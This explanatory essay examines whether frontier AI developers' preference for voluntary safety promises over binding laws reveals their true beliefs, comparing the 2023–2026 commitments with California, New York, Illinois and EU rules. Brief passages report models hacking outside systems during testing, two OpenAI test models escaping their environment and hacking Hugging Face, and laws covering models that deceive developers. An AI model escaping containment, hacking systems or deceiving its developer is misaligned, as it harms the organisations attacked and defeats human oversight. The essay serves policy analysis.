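# Why AI developers accept voluntary safety commitments and resist the same duties in law, and what this shows about their beliefs

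## What is the argument from voluntary promises to real beliefs?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have made safety promises to governments, but they have often opposed bills that would have turned similar promises into legal duties. Some critics conclude that the companies do not believe their own warnings of catastrophe.

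OpenAI's conduct in California is the usual example. In July 2023 the company joined several others in promising the White House "internal and external red-teaming" of their models (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it can do, and "external" meant that outsiders would do some of the testing.

A year later the California legislature was debating *SB 1047*, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered much the same ground. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as an attack with a biological weapon. The version that the legislature passed would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener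 to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, endorsed the aim of safe development but argued that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. He listed the White House promises, including OpenAI's, among the federal efforts already under way. Wiener replied that the bill asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing" (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

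The White House promise and the bill both called for testing against grave harms and for some outside scrutiny, though they did not match exactly. The bill's auditor would have checked whether a developer complied with the bill rather than probed a model for dangers, and the promise applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. OpenAI accepted the promise and opposed the bill. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* quotes a group of former OpenAI employees who criticized Altman for opposing the bill: "Sam Altman, our former boss, has repeatedly called for AI regulation. Now ..."

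### The danger, and two kinds of duty

The catastrophe in question is larger than the harms people usually associate with chatbots. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* lists four sources of it: people who use AI to build weapons or spread disinformation, competition that pushes companies and countries to neglect safety, accidents at careless organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. Developers' warnings are increasingly about loss of control. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects that warning with others that Anthropic and Google DeepMind issued the same day.

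Such fears are common outside the companies too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the essayist Scott Alexander (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

A company can take on a duty to guard against these dangers in two ways. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to a government or to the public that no statute requires and that specifies no legal penalty. A statutory obligation is a duty set by legislation, which an authority can enforce. Two examples from 2026 have nearly the same content. On 29 September, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House and agreed, among other things, that an independent outside auditor should assess their safety controls.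 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements; President Trump called it morally binding. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that Illinois passed SB 315, which makes an independent audit mandatory for large frontier developers. A signatory could leave the accord and face bad press and angry officials, but a developer covered by SB 315 would still be legally required to have the audit.

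### Reading beliefs from choices

The critics' inference borrows the idea of revealed preference from economics. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from what someone chooses rather than what they say. A revealed belief is the probability that someone assigns to an event, also inferred from their choices.

Suppose, for example, that flood insurance costs $500 a year and pays $100,000 if the house floods. A homeowner who cares only about average gains and losses will buy it if they think the yearly chance of a flood is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $100,000 is $500. If this homeowner tells everyone on the street that a flood is coming but turns the policy down, a neighbour who knows the policy's terms can reason that the homeowner does not believe the chance is above 0.5%.

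The neighbour could be wrong, though. The homeowner may be sure the flood is coming but need the $500 for something that feels more urgent this month, or may have read the small print and decided that the insurer would never pay. Both possibilities have counterparts in the dispute over AI companies, where binding law takes the place of the policy.

### The argument in steps

With the developers in the homeowner's place, the argument has five steps:

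1. The developers say that the risk from advanced AI is grave.
2. Law would reduce that risk more reliably than promises, because law binds a company's rivals and outlasts its changes of mind.
3. Anyone who believed that the risk is grave, and that law would reduce it more reliably, would prefer law.
4. The developers prefer promises.
5. So the developers do not believe that the risk is grave.

The argument has a logical gap, whatever the evidence shows. Step 2 is a claim about the world, while step 3 is about people who *believe* that claim. The conclusion therefore also depends on the developers themselves thinking that law would work better. If they doubt it, they can fear AI as much as they say and still consistently prefer promises.

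The developers clearly call the risk grave in essays and interviews. It is less obvious whether they have said the same in documents they signed, because that depends on what the companies promised and how they worded it.

The critics can quote the developers to argue that law works better than voluntary promises. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", a line quoted by VandeHei and Allen. California's later and milder AI safety bill, SB 53, rested on similar reasoning. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way to codify the companies' voluntary commitments and so "establish a level playing field".

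But opposing a particular law from a particular government is different from opposing law in general. OpenAI argued in 2024 that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts and leave the country with weaker protection against the worst harms. David Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, sees no prospect of sensible rules from the present US administration, which Karpf believes has wrecked the government's capacity to regulate (*The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*). Two facts matter when comparing voluntary and legal duties: what can happen to a company that breaks each kind, and whether the companies have kept promises that no one can enforce.

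The argument depends most on step 3, from belief to preference, and this step is stronger than its critics tend to allow. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none did. Suppose two developers would both prefer that both were careful than that both raced. If one is careful, the other gains customers and a technical lead by racing, but if one races, the other falls behind by being careful. A promise barely changes those incentives, whereas a legal penalty changes them for both companies at once. So a developer who fears a catastrophe, and who says that only competition stops it from slowing down, ought to welcome a law that slows everyone.

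The reasoning weakens if some rivals are beyond the law's reach, as Chinese developers are for a California law. It also weakens if the developer thinks the world is safer if it, rather than a rival, wins. According to Karpf, the leader of every big lab has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his own company getting there first. A leader who believed this could dread the technology and still resist any rule that might make the company lose its lead. This part of the argument therefore raises the questions of how much an observer can infer about belief from the choice, and whether other explanations fit the record better.

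The claim that developers prefer promises to law treats them as a single agent, but their positions have varied. On the day OpenAI sent its letter against SB 1047, Amodei wrote to Newsom about the amended bill, and DailyAI read his letter as apparent support. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were backing the Illinois audit law. The opposition came from Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google among its partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. How far the premise holds, and for which companies, depends on how they responded when similar duties were written into law and on what their own calls for binding law show.

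### Three conclusions that look alike

People who say that the companies "don't mean it" can have quite different things in mind.

Some people who make this argument mean that the developers do not believe in the risk. Alexander rejects several versions of this view: that talk of doom is advertising for a powerful product, that it distracts from present harms such as plagiarism, or that it is a pretext for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander's best evidence against them is that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with AI safety researchers in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while not employed in the technology industry, so the concern probably did not begin as a sales pitch for either company. This is good evidence that Amodei believes in the risk, but it is little help in judging executives who came to the subject later.

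Critics accuse AI developers of using a pretext to hide self-interest both when they oppose regulation and when they ask for it. In 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan for more regulation "regulatory capture" because large labs could absorb costs that start-ups could not. The critics may be right in both cases, but then a developer's choice between promises and law is little evidence of self-interest, and the suspicion must rest on something else.

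Other critics accept that the developers believe in the risk but say they put other interests first. Karpf writes that the warnings are more than marketing and that "these guys do believe what they are saying," but that they will abandon any promise once it becomes inconvenient. The Center for AI Safety argues more gently that even companies with the best intentions face pressure from the profit motive, and that voluntary policies do not protect them against it. In Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), Evan Greer, the digital rights group's director, tells the public to distrust the industry's leaders but still take the danger seriously. None of these arguments depends on the developers bluffing about the risk. The former OpenAI employees probably belong in this group as well, since their doubts were about Altman's commitment to safety.

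The developers may also believe in the risk but think that the proposed law would not help, or would not help yet. This is OpenAI's stated position in its 2024 letter. People who regard voluntary commitments as a normal first stage of regulation hold a somewhat similar view. Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later built formal rules on them. Trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it works before a legislature makes it compulsory. The companies' 2023 promises fit this account, since the signatories intended them to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) likewise welcomed the 2026 accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard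 for self-regulation.

Even legislators who favour binding rules sometimes ask for a voluntary promise first. In September 2026 the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws called on the companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development. They stressed that it would not replace government action, and they wanted it because it would be faster (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Senator Scott Wiener's office). Their request doesn't suggest that they think the risk is small.

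Wildeford is less sure that AI can follow aviation's path. Airlines had decades to develop their standards and could learn from each crash, whereas AI capabilities advance much faster and the first true disaster might leave no chance to revise the rules. On that view, the first-stage defence holds only for a limited time, and developers have more to explain if they still prefer promises as the danger they describe gets closer.

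The three readings also call for different responses. If the developers do not believe in the risk, their warnings are not evidence of it, and a legislator should consult other experts. If they believe in it but put other interests first, their warnings are still evidence, and the case for law is stronger because the companies cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. If they object only to the proposed law, they should be able to name one they would accept. OpenAI named some federal bills in its 2024 letter. The one most directly about safety was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI said would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

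## What did the companies promise, and in what words?

Between July 2023 and September 2026, the leading developers made safety promises to governments. They gave the White House a list of pledges, joined a longer set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, and signed testing agreements with government institutes. In 2026 they also agreed to an unpublished framework for reviewing new models and signed a short accord alongside President Trump. The wording of these documents shows how much the companies gave up by signing and which dangers they were willing to name formally as well as in essays and interviews.

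### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They promised to red-team their models, to work towards sharing safety information with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, build ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what new models could and could not do, and research harms such as bias. They also promised to develop AI that helped with problems such as cancer and climate change, which a developer could do largely through its normal business.

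The verbs in the commitments vary in strength. The companies "commit to" red-teaming but only "work toward" sharing information, and they "prioritize" research on societal risks without saying what it takes priority over. An outsider can check whether a company published a report with a new model, but it is much harder to check whether the company gave "significant attention" to a danger, which is the standard the signatories set themselves when testing for the worst risks.

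Those risks included help with making biological, chemical and radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, AI control of physical systems, and a model's capacity to copy itself. Self-copying is close to the loss of control that developers now warn about, but in the White House text it is one item to test for, on the same list as bias and discrimination. Human extinction does not appear in the text. So by 2023 the companies had formally acknowledged the danger, but in a much milder form than their leaders describe today.

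As Ee and O'Brien noticed, the companies also never explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. They did not say whether senior staff had to see the results first, or whether outside testers would get the final version of a model or an earlier one that further training might change. A company could therefore test a model, find and report a serious danger, and release the model anyway without breaking any of the commitments.

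In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. A later signatory brought the total to sixteen. The September companies signed nearly the same eight commitments, but with a different scope clause.

The July promises about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. Suppose capability fits on a single scale, the best model on the market scores 100, and a company whose own best model scores 60 releases one that scores 80. The September wording covers the new model, but the July wording doesn't. The change made sense for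 the newcomers because the July clause would have required little of companies that trailed the leaders.

The July clause is also ambiguous. It gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the current frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover every later model that is more powerful than those two. If it means the day of each release, they cover only a model that is more powerful than any other on the market, and a company could release a very capable model without red-teaming it and still keep its promise, as long as a competitor's model was more powerful. Under either reading, the promises don't cover a cheaper model that is no more powerful than its predecessor, however many people use it.

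The September signatories also obtained some extra qualifications. They would attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law, regulation and their contractual obligations. A company negotiates its own contracts, so it partly controls the last of these exceptions.

In both versions, the companies "intend" the promises "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause sets no end date, and "intend" is weaker than "undertake". The clause also doesn't specify whose regulations count. It is unclear whether a California law on safety testing would end the promise to red-team, since it would bind companies in one state and cover only some of the eight subjects. Because regulations need only cover substantially the same issues,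 a law weaker than the promise could still replace it.

This clause matters to the dispute over the developers' beliefs because it shows that the signatories expected law to follow. The White House preamble is more explicit, calling the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", but it is in the administration's voice. The companies' own part of the text is much vaguer, describing the commitments as consistent with existing law and "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Even so, a signatory can't easily claim now that it understood the promises as a permanent substitute for legislation. But no signatory promised to support any particular bill, so OpenAI did not break any promise in the 2023 text when it opposed SB 1047 a year later.

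### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, the companies partly closed the gap between testing and release at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with developers outside the United States such as Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu.ai in China. Four more had joined by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

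Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate measures against it. The company must assess its models against those thresholds before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model gets too close to a threshold, the company adds safeguards and judges how much risk remains. It continues only if the remaining risk is below the threshold.

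For example, a company might decide that none of its models should give a novice enough help to produce a dangerous virus. If tests showed that a new model could, the company might train the model to refuse such requests and tighten security around its weights. If those measures failed, the company had promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This commitment goes further than any of the 2023 pledges. Companies that sell AI agreed in writing that some AI might be too dangerous to build, and that they would not build such AI. The wording is also closer to what their leaders say in public because it refers to "severe" and "intolerable" risks, although each company decides which risks those are.

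The company also controls most of the procedure that triggers the promise. It sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The signatories added that their approaches "may evolve in the future", and that they would publish any changes with their reasons. A developer whose new model crossed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons and still comply with the wording of the commitment. The duty to explain still has some value, because rivals, journalists and officials can read the explanation and object. But the companies also reserved the right to withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. On outside scrutiny, they promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments,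 academics and others take part.

An observer can't tell from the signature alone whether a company expected to reach a threshold. A company that thought catastrophic AI was a fantasy could have signed all this without hesitation, since it would never expect to reach one. If it did expect to reach one soon, it was giving up a real option by signing, unless it planned to rewrite the threshold.

The scope is a little wider than in the July 2023 commitments. The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that catches up with the leader is covered. They reaffirmed the main items from the White House list as current best practice. They set no end date and did not repeat the clause that kept the earlier commitments in force until regulation.

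The membership also matters for the argument from belief, because a developer who fears a race with rivals that American law can't reach has some reason to value a promise that Zhipu.ai can sign. The strength of that reason depends on whether such signatories follow through, and METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Zhipu among the companies that had agreed to the commitments without publishing a framework.

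### Agreements to let governments test models

A company that tests its own models has a stake in the result. Governments began asking for their own access to the models in November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union attended a session on safety testing with ten companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

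The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the summary it published as chair, is mostly about what governments would do. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models, and planned to invest in the capacity to do it. The participants agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment, and that developers share responsibility for the testing. But no company promised in the summary to hand over a model.

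The first American agreements were more concrete. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies "feedback" on possible safety improvements.

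The announcement came eight days after OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. OpenAI was willing to show unreleased models to federal testers in the same month that it opposed a state law with a compulsory auditor. The timing fits two explanations equally well. OpenAI may have accepted the federal arrangement because it was voluntary, or because it believed that safety at the frontier was a federal matter, which was its stated objection to the bill.

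In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI's testers versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can then see what the underlying model can do when it has not been trained or filtered to refuse. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities.

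NIST's 2024 announcement does not cover how a company may withdraw, how long the testers get, or what happens if they find something alarming. It gives the institute no power to delay a release. Most likely, a developer can leave, and can release a model whatever the testers think of it, because the arrangement is voluntary and the feedback is advice. A company that ignored a serious warning would still have to deal with the officials who gave it.

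Governments can also disrupt voluntary access. Sometime before October 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It then reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). No statute required the companies to give Britain access, so they could not cite a legal duty as a reason to refuse the administration's request.

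### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in much of the world's software. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it. The White House then drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that included a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

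Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of leaders from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on planes. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

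Reports differ on who changed Trump's mind. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the adviser David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But one of its sources said the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation, which Sacks shared. Semafor put more weight on the industry, reporting that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order and that OpenAI had supported it. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame. There is better evidence that the calls took place than for any account of what the callers said.

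If the reports are right, the heads of two frontier developers resisted a measure that was already voluntary. The draft explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice. On his reasoning, voluntary measures make compulsory ones more likely because they create the tests, offices and habits that a later law would need. The usual suspicion is nearly the opposite, that companies adopt voluntary measures to keep legislation away.

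Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, but they took the objections seriously. A company that waits for a 90-day review ships later than a rival that skips it. CAISI might also struggle to keep up, since developers had recently released six models within three months. Officials who help choose which "trusted partners" get early access to a model can also favour some companies over others.

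Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, suggested that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

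The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a narrow scope. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process to measure their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside that definition. Agencies had 60 days to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model qualified and provide access to it. The 30 days come before the model's release to other trusted partners, not its public release, so the public might get the model considerably later. The official text keeps the draft's sentence ruling out mandatory licensing.

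*Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the order an important step. The White House said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would be government overreach.

On 4 August the administration presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies there agreed to it, but the administration chose not to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The known terms come from press reports and people familiar with the discussions. The framework apparently covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.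 Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of officials will review them.

Some of the reported terms are stricter than "voluntary" suggests. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Many earlier proposals covered a model's release but not the company's private use of it beforehand, and these terms would address that gap. However, the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most.

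The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued for it. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Only the companies and the government can compare a company's conduct with this promise, whereas anyone can do so with the White House and Seoul commitments. The public cannot even establish which models the promise covers.

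### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment of 29 September is a short public document signed by Trump and six executives: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk and Zuckerberg signed even though they had reportedly helped to stop the May order. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both the White House and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

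The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* report quotes at length. Each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make a separate assessment, and an independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports.

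The accord goes further than the earlier promises in some respects. It includes "alignment" as something to monitor, whereas the 2023 signatories had listed only particular abilities, such as self-copying. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". "Ensure" is a strong verb. The promise followed disclosures over the summer by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

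The outside auditor has a more limited role. The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which means as the company intended. A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The four layers also include no threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, and no promise to stop like the one made in Seoul. A developer could discover an alarming capability, report it to the board committee and keep training the model while still following the procedure.

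The declaration begins, "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which gives no signatory a duty to check on the others. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. The agreement nonetheless depends partly on outside auditors.

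The signatories did leave open the possibility of turning the accord into law later, according to the Free Press Journal. Zuckerberg similarly told reporters that "this is a start". But the 2023 commitments were tied more closely to legislation, because the companies intended them to last until regulation took over. The Biden administration had also promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, whereas Trump, as Duball noted, still opposed a federal law the day after the accord was signed.

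## How did they respond when similar duties were written into law?

Critics say that developers resisted in law the same duties they had accepted voluntarily. Whether the duties were the same depends on the wording of five texts. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but the code fills in the details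 of duties in the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way.

### Six duties compared

In the table below, a plus sign marks a rule that required more than the companies had promised by then. The signs cover only what a rule requires, not the consequences of breaking it. The California entries come from the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Most of the others come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

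| Duty | Pledges | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes (Seoul, 2024) | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, may be a summary |
| Follow it | Implied, but the company can rewrite it | + Yes, and it must meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, on the company's own terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allow outside testing | External red-teaming (2023); outside audit of controls (September 2026) | + Annual compliance audit | Only disclose whether outsiders took part | Only disclose | + Annual compliance audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
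| Report incidents | "Work toward" sharing safety information | + Within 72 hours | + Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | + Within 72 hours | + Yes | + Within 2 to 15 days |
| Secure model weights | Protect unreleased weights (2023) | + Reasonable protection, even against sophisticated attackers | Describe and follow the company's own practices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold a dangerous model | Yes, above a threshold the company sets (Seoul) | + No release at "unreasonable risk" | No separate ban | Dropped before signing | Not among its main duties | Plan to intervene if risk becomes unacceptable |

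SB 1047 went beyond the pledges on five of the six duties, while each of the texts that took effect went beyond them on only one or two.

SB 1047 demanded much more of safety frameworks than the Seoul commitments did. Both let a company write its own framework, but under SB 1047 the protections in it had to be good enough to satisfy a legal duty of reasonable care against mass casualties and comparable harms. A company that followed a weak framework could have kept its Seoul commitment and still violated SB 1047. SB 53 returned to something like the Seoul arrangement. It requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it and not mislead anyone about it, but sets no minimum for how much risk the framework must remove.

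The duty to withhold a dangerous model is harder to compare, because the Seoul pledge was broader than SB 1047 in one respect and the bill was stricter in another. The companies had promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risk they could not bring below their threshold. SB 1047 restricted only the release of such a model and its use for anything beyond training and evaluation, so a developer could have gone on training it. But under the bill, a court could have disagreed with the company's own judgement of the risk.

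SB 53 can make a developer's own promise enforceable, though it has no ban of this kind. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. If it releases one anyway, the state attorney general can sue it for failing to comply with its framework. The developer can avoid this by rewriting the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

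On outside testing, SB 53 and RAISE require less than the companies promised the White House in 2023. Both laws only require a developer to disclose whether it used outside testers. Illinois requires an annual outside audit, but the start date for that duty and for the large developers' frameworks is January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois had already passed the audit requirement when six companies promised outside audits at the White House in September 2026.

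All the laws went further than the pledges on incident reports, but they define an incident differently. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this itself, although no California rule required it to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, the company would probably have had to report the escape within 72 hours.

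SB 1047 also contained duties that were not in any pledge. Developers had to be able to shut down a model and every copy they controlled, and a senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

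"The same duties" is therefore a poor description of SB 1047 as a whole. Senator Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill asked labs to do what they had already promised, but he was referring to testing large models for catastrophic risks, as TechYes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress* reported, and he was right on that point. The description fits SB 53 much better. The legislature wrote in that bill that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and that it wanted a mandate because not all of them reported consistently. The critics' case would be much stronger if developers had resisted SB 53 as hard as they resisted SB 1047.

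### Where each company stood on SB 1047

OpenAI barely criticised the bill's duties in its letter of August 2024. Wiener said that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, but OpenAI's Jason Kwon did object to the state attorney general and a new state board overseeing risks from biological and nuclear weapons, which he thought federal agencies should manage. Kwon named no test, report or safeguard that OpenAI would find impossible. His other arguments were that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California.

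Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, and it argued that developers would stop releasing models this way if they feared being blamed for what others did with them. The bill's final text partly met this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The duty of reasonable care had no such limit, so a company that published a model's weights still had to consider how others might modify it.

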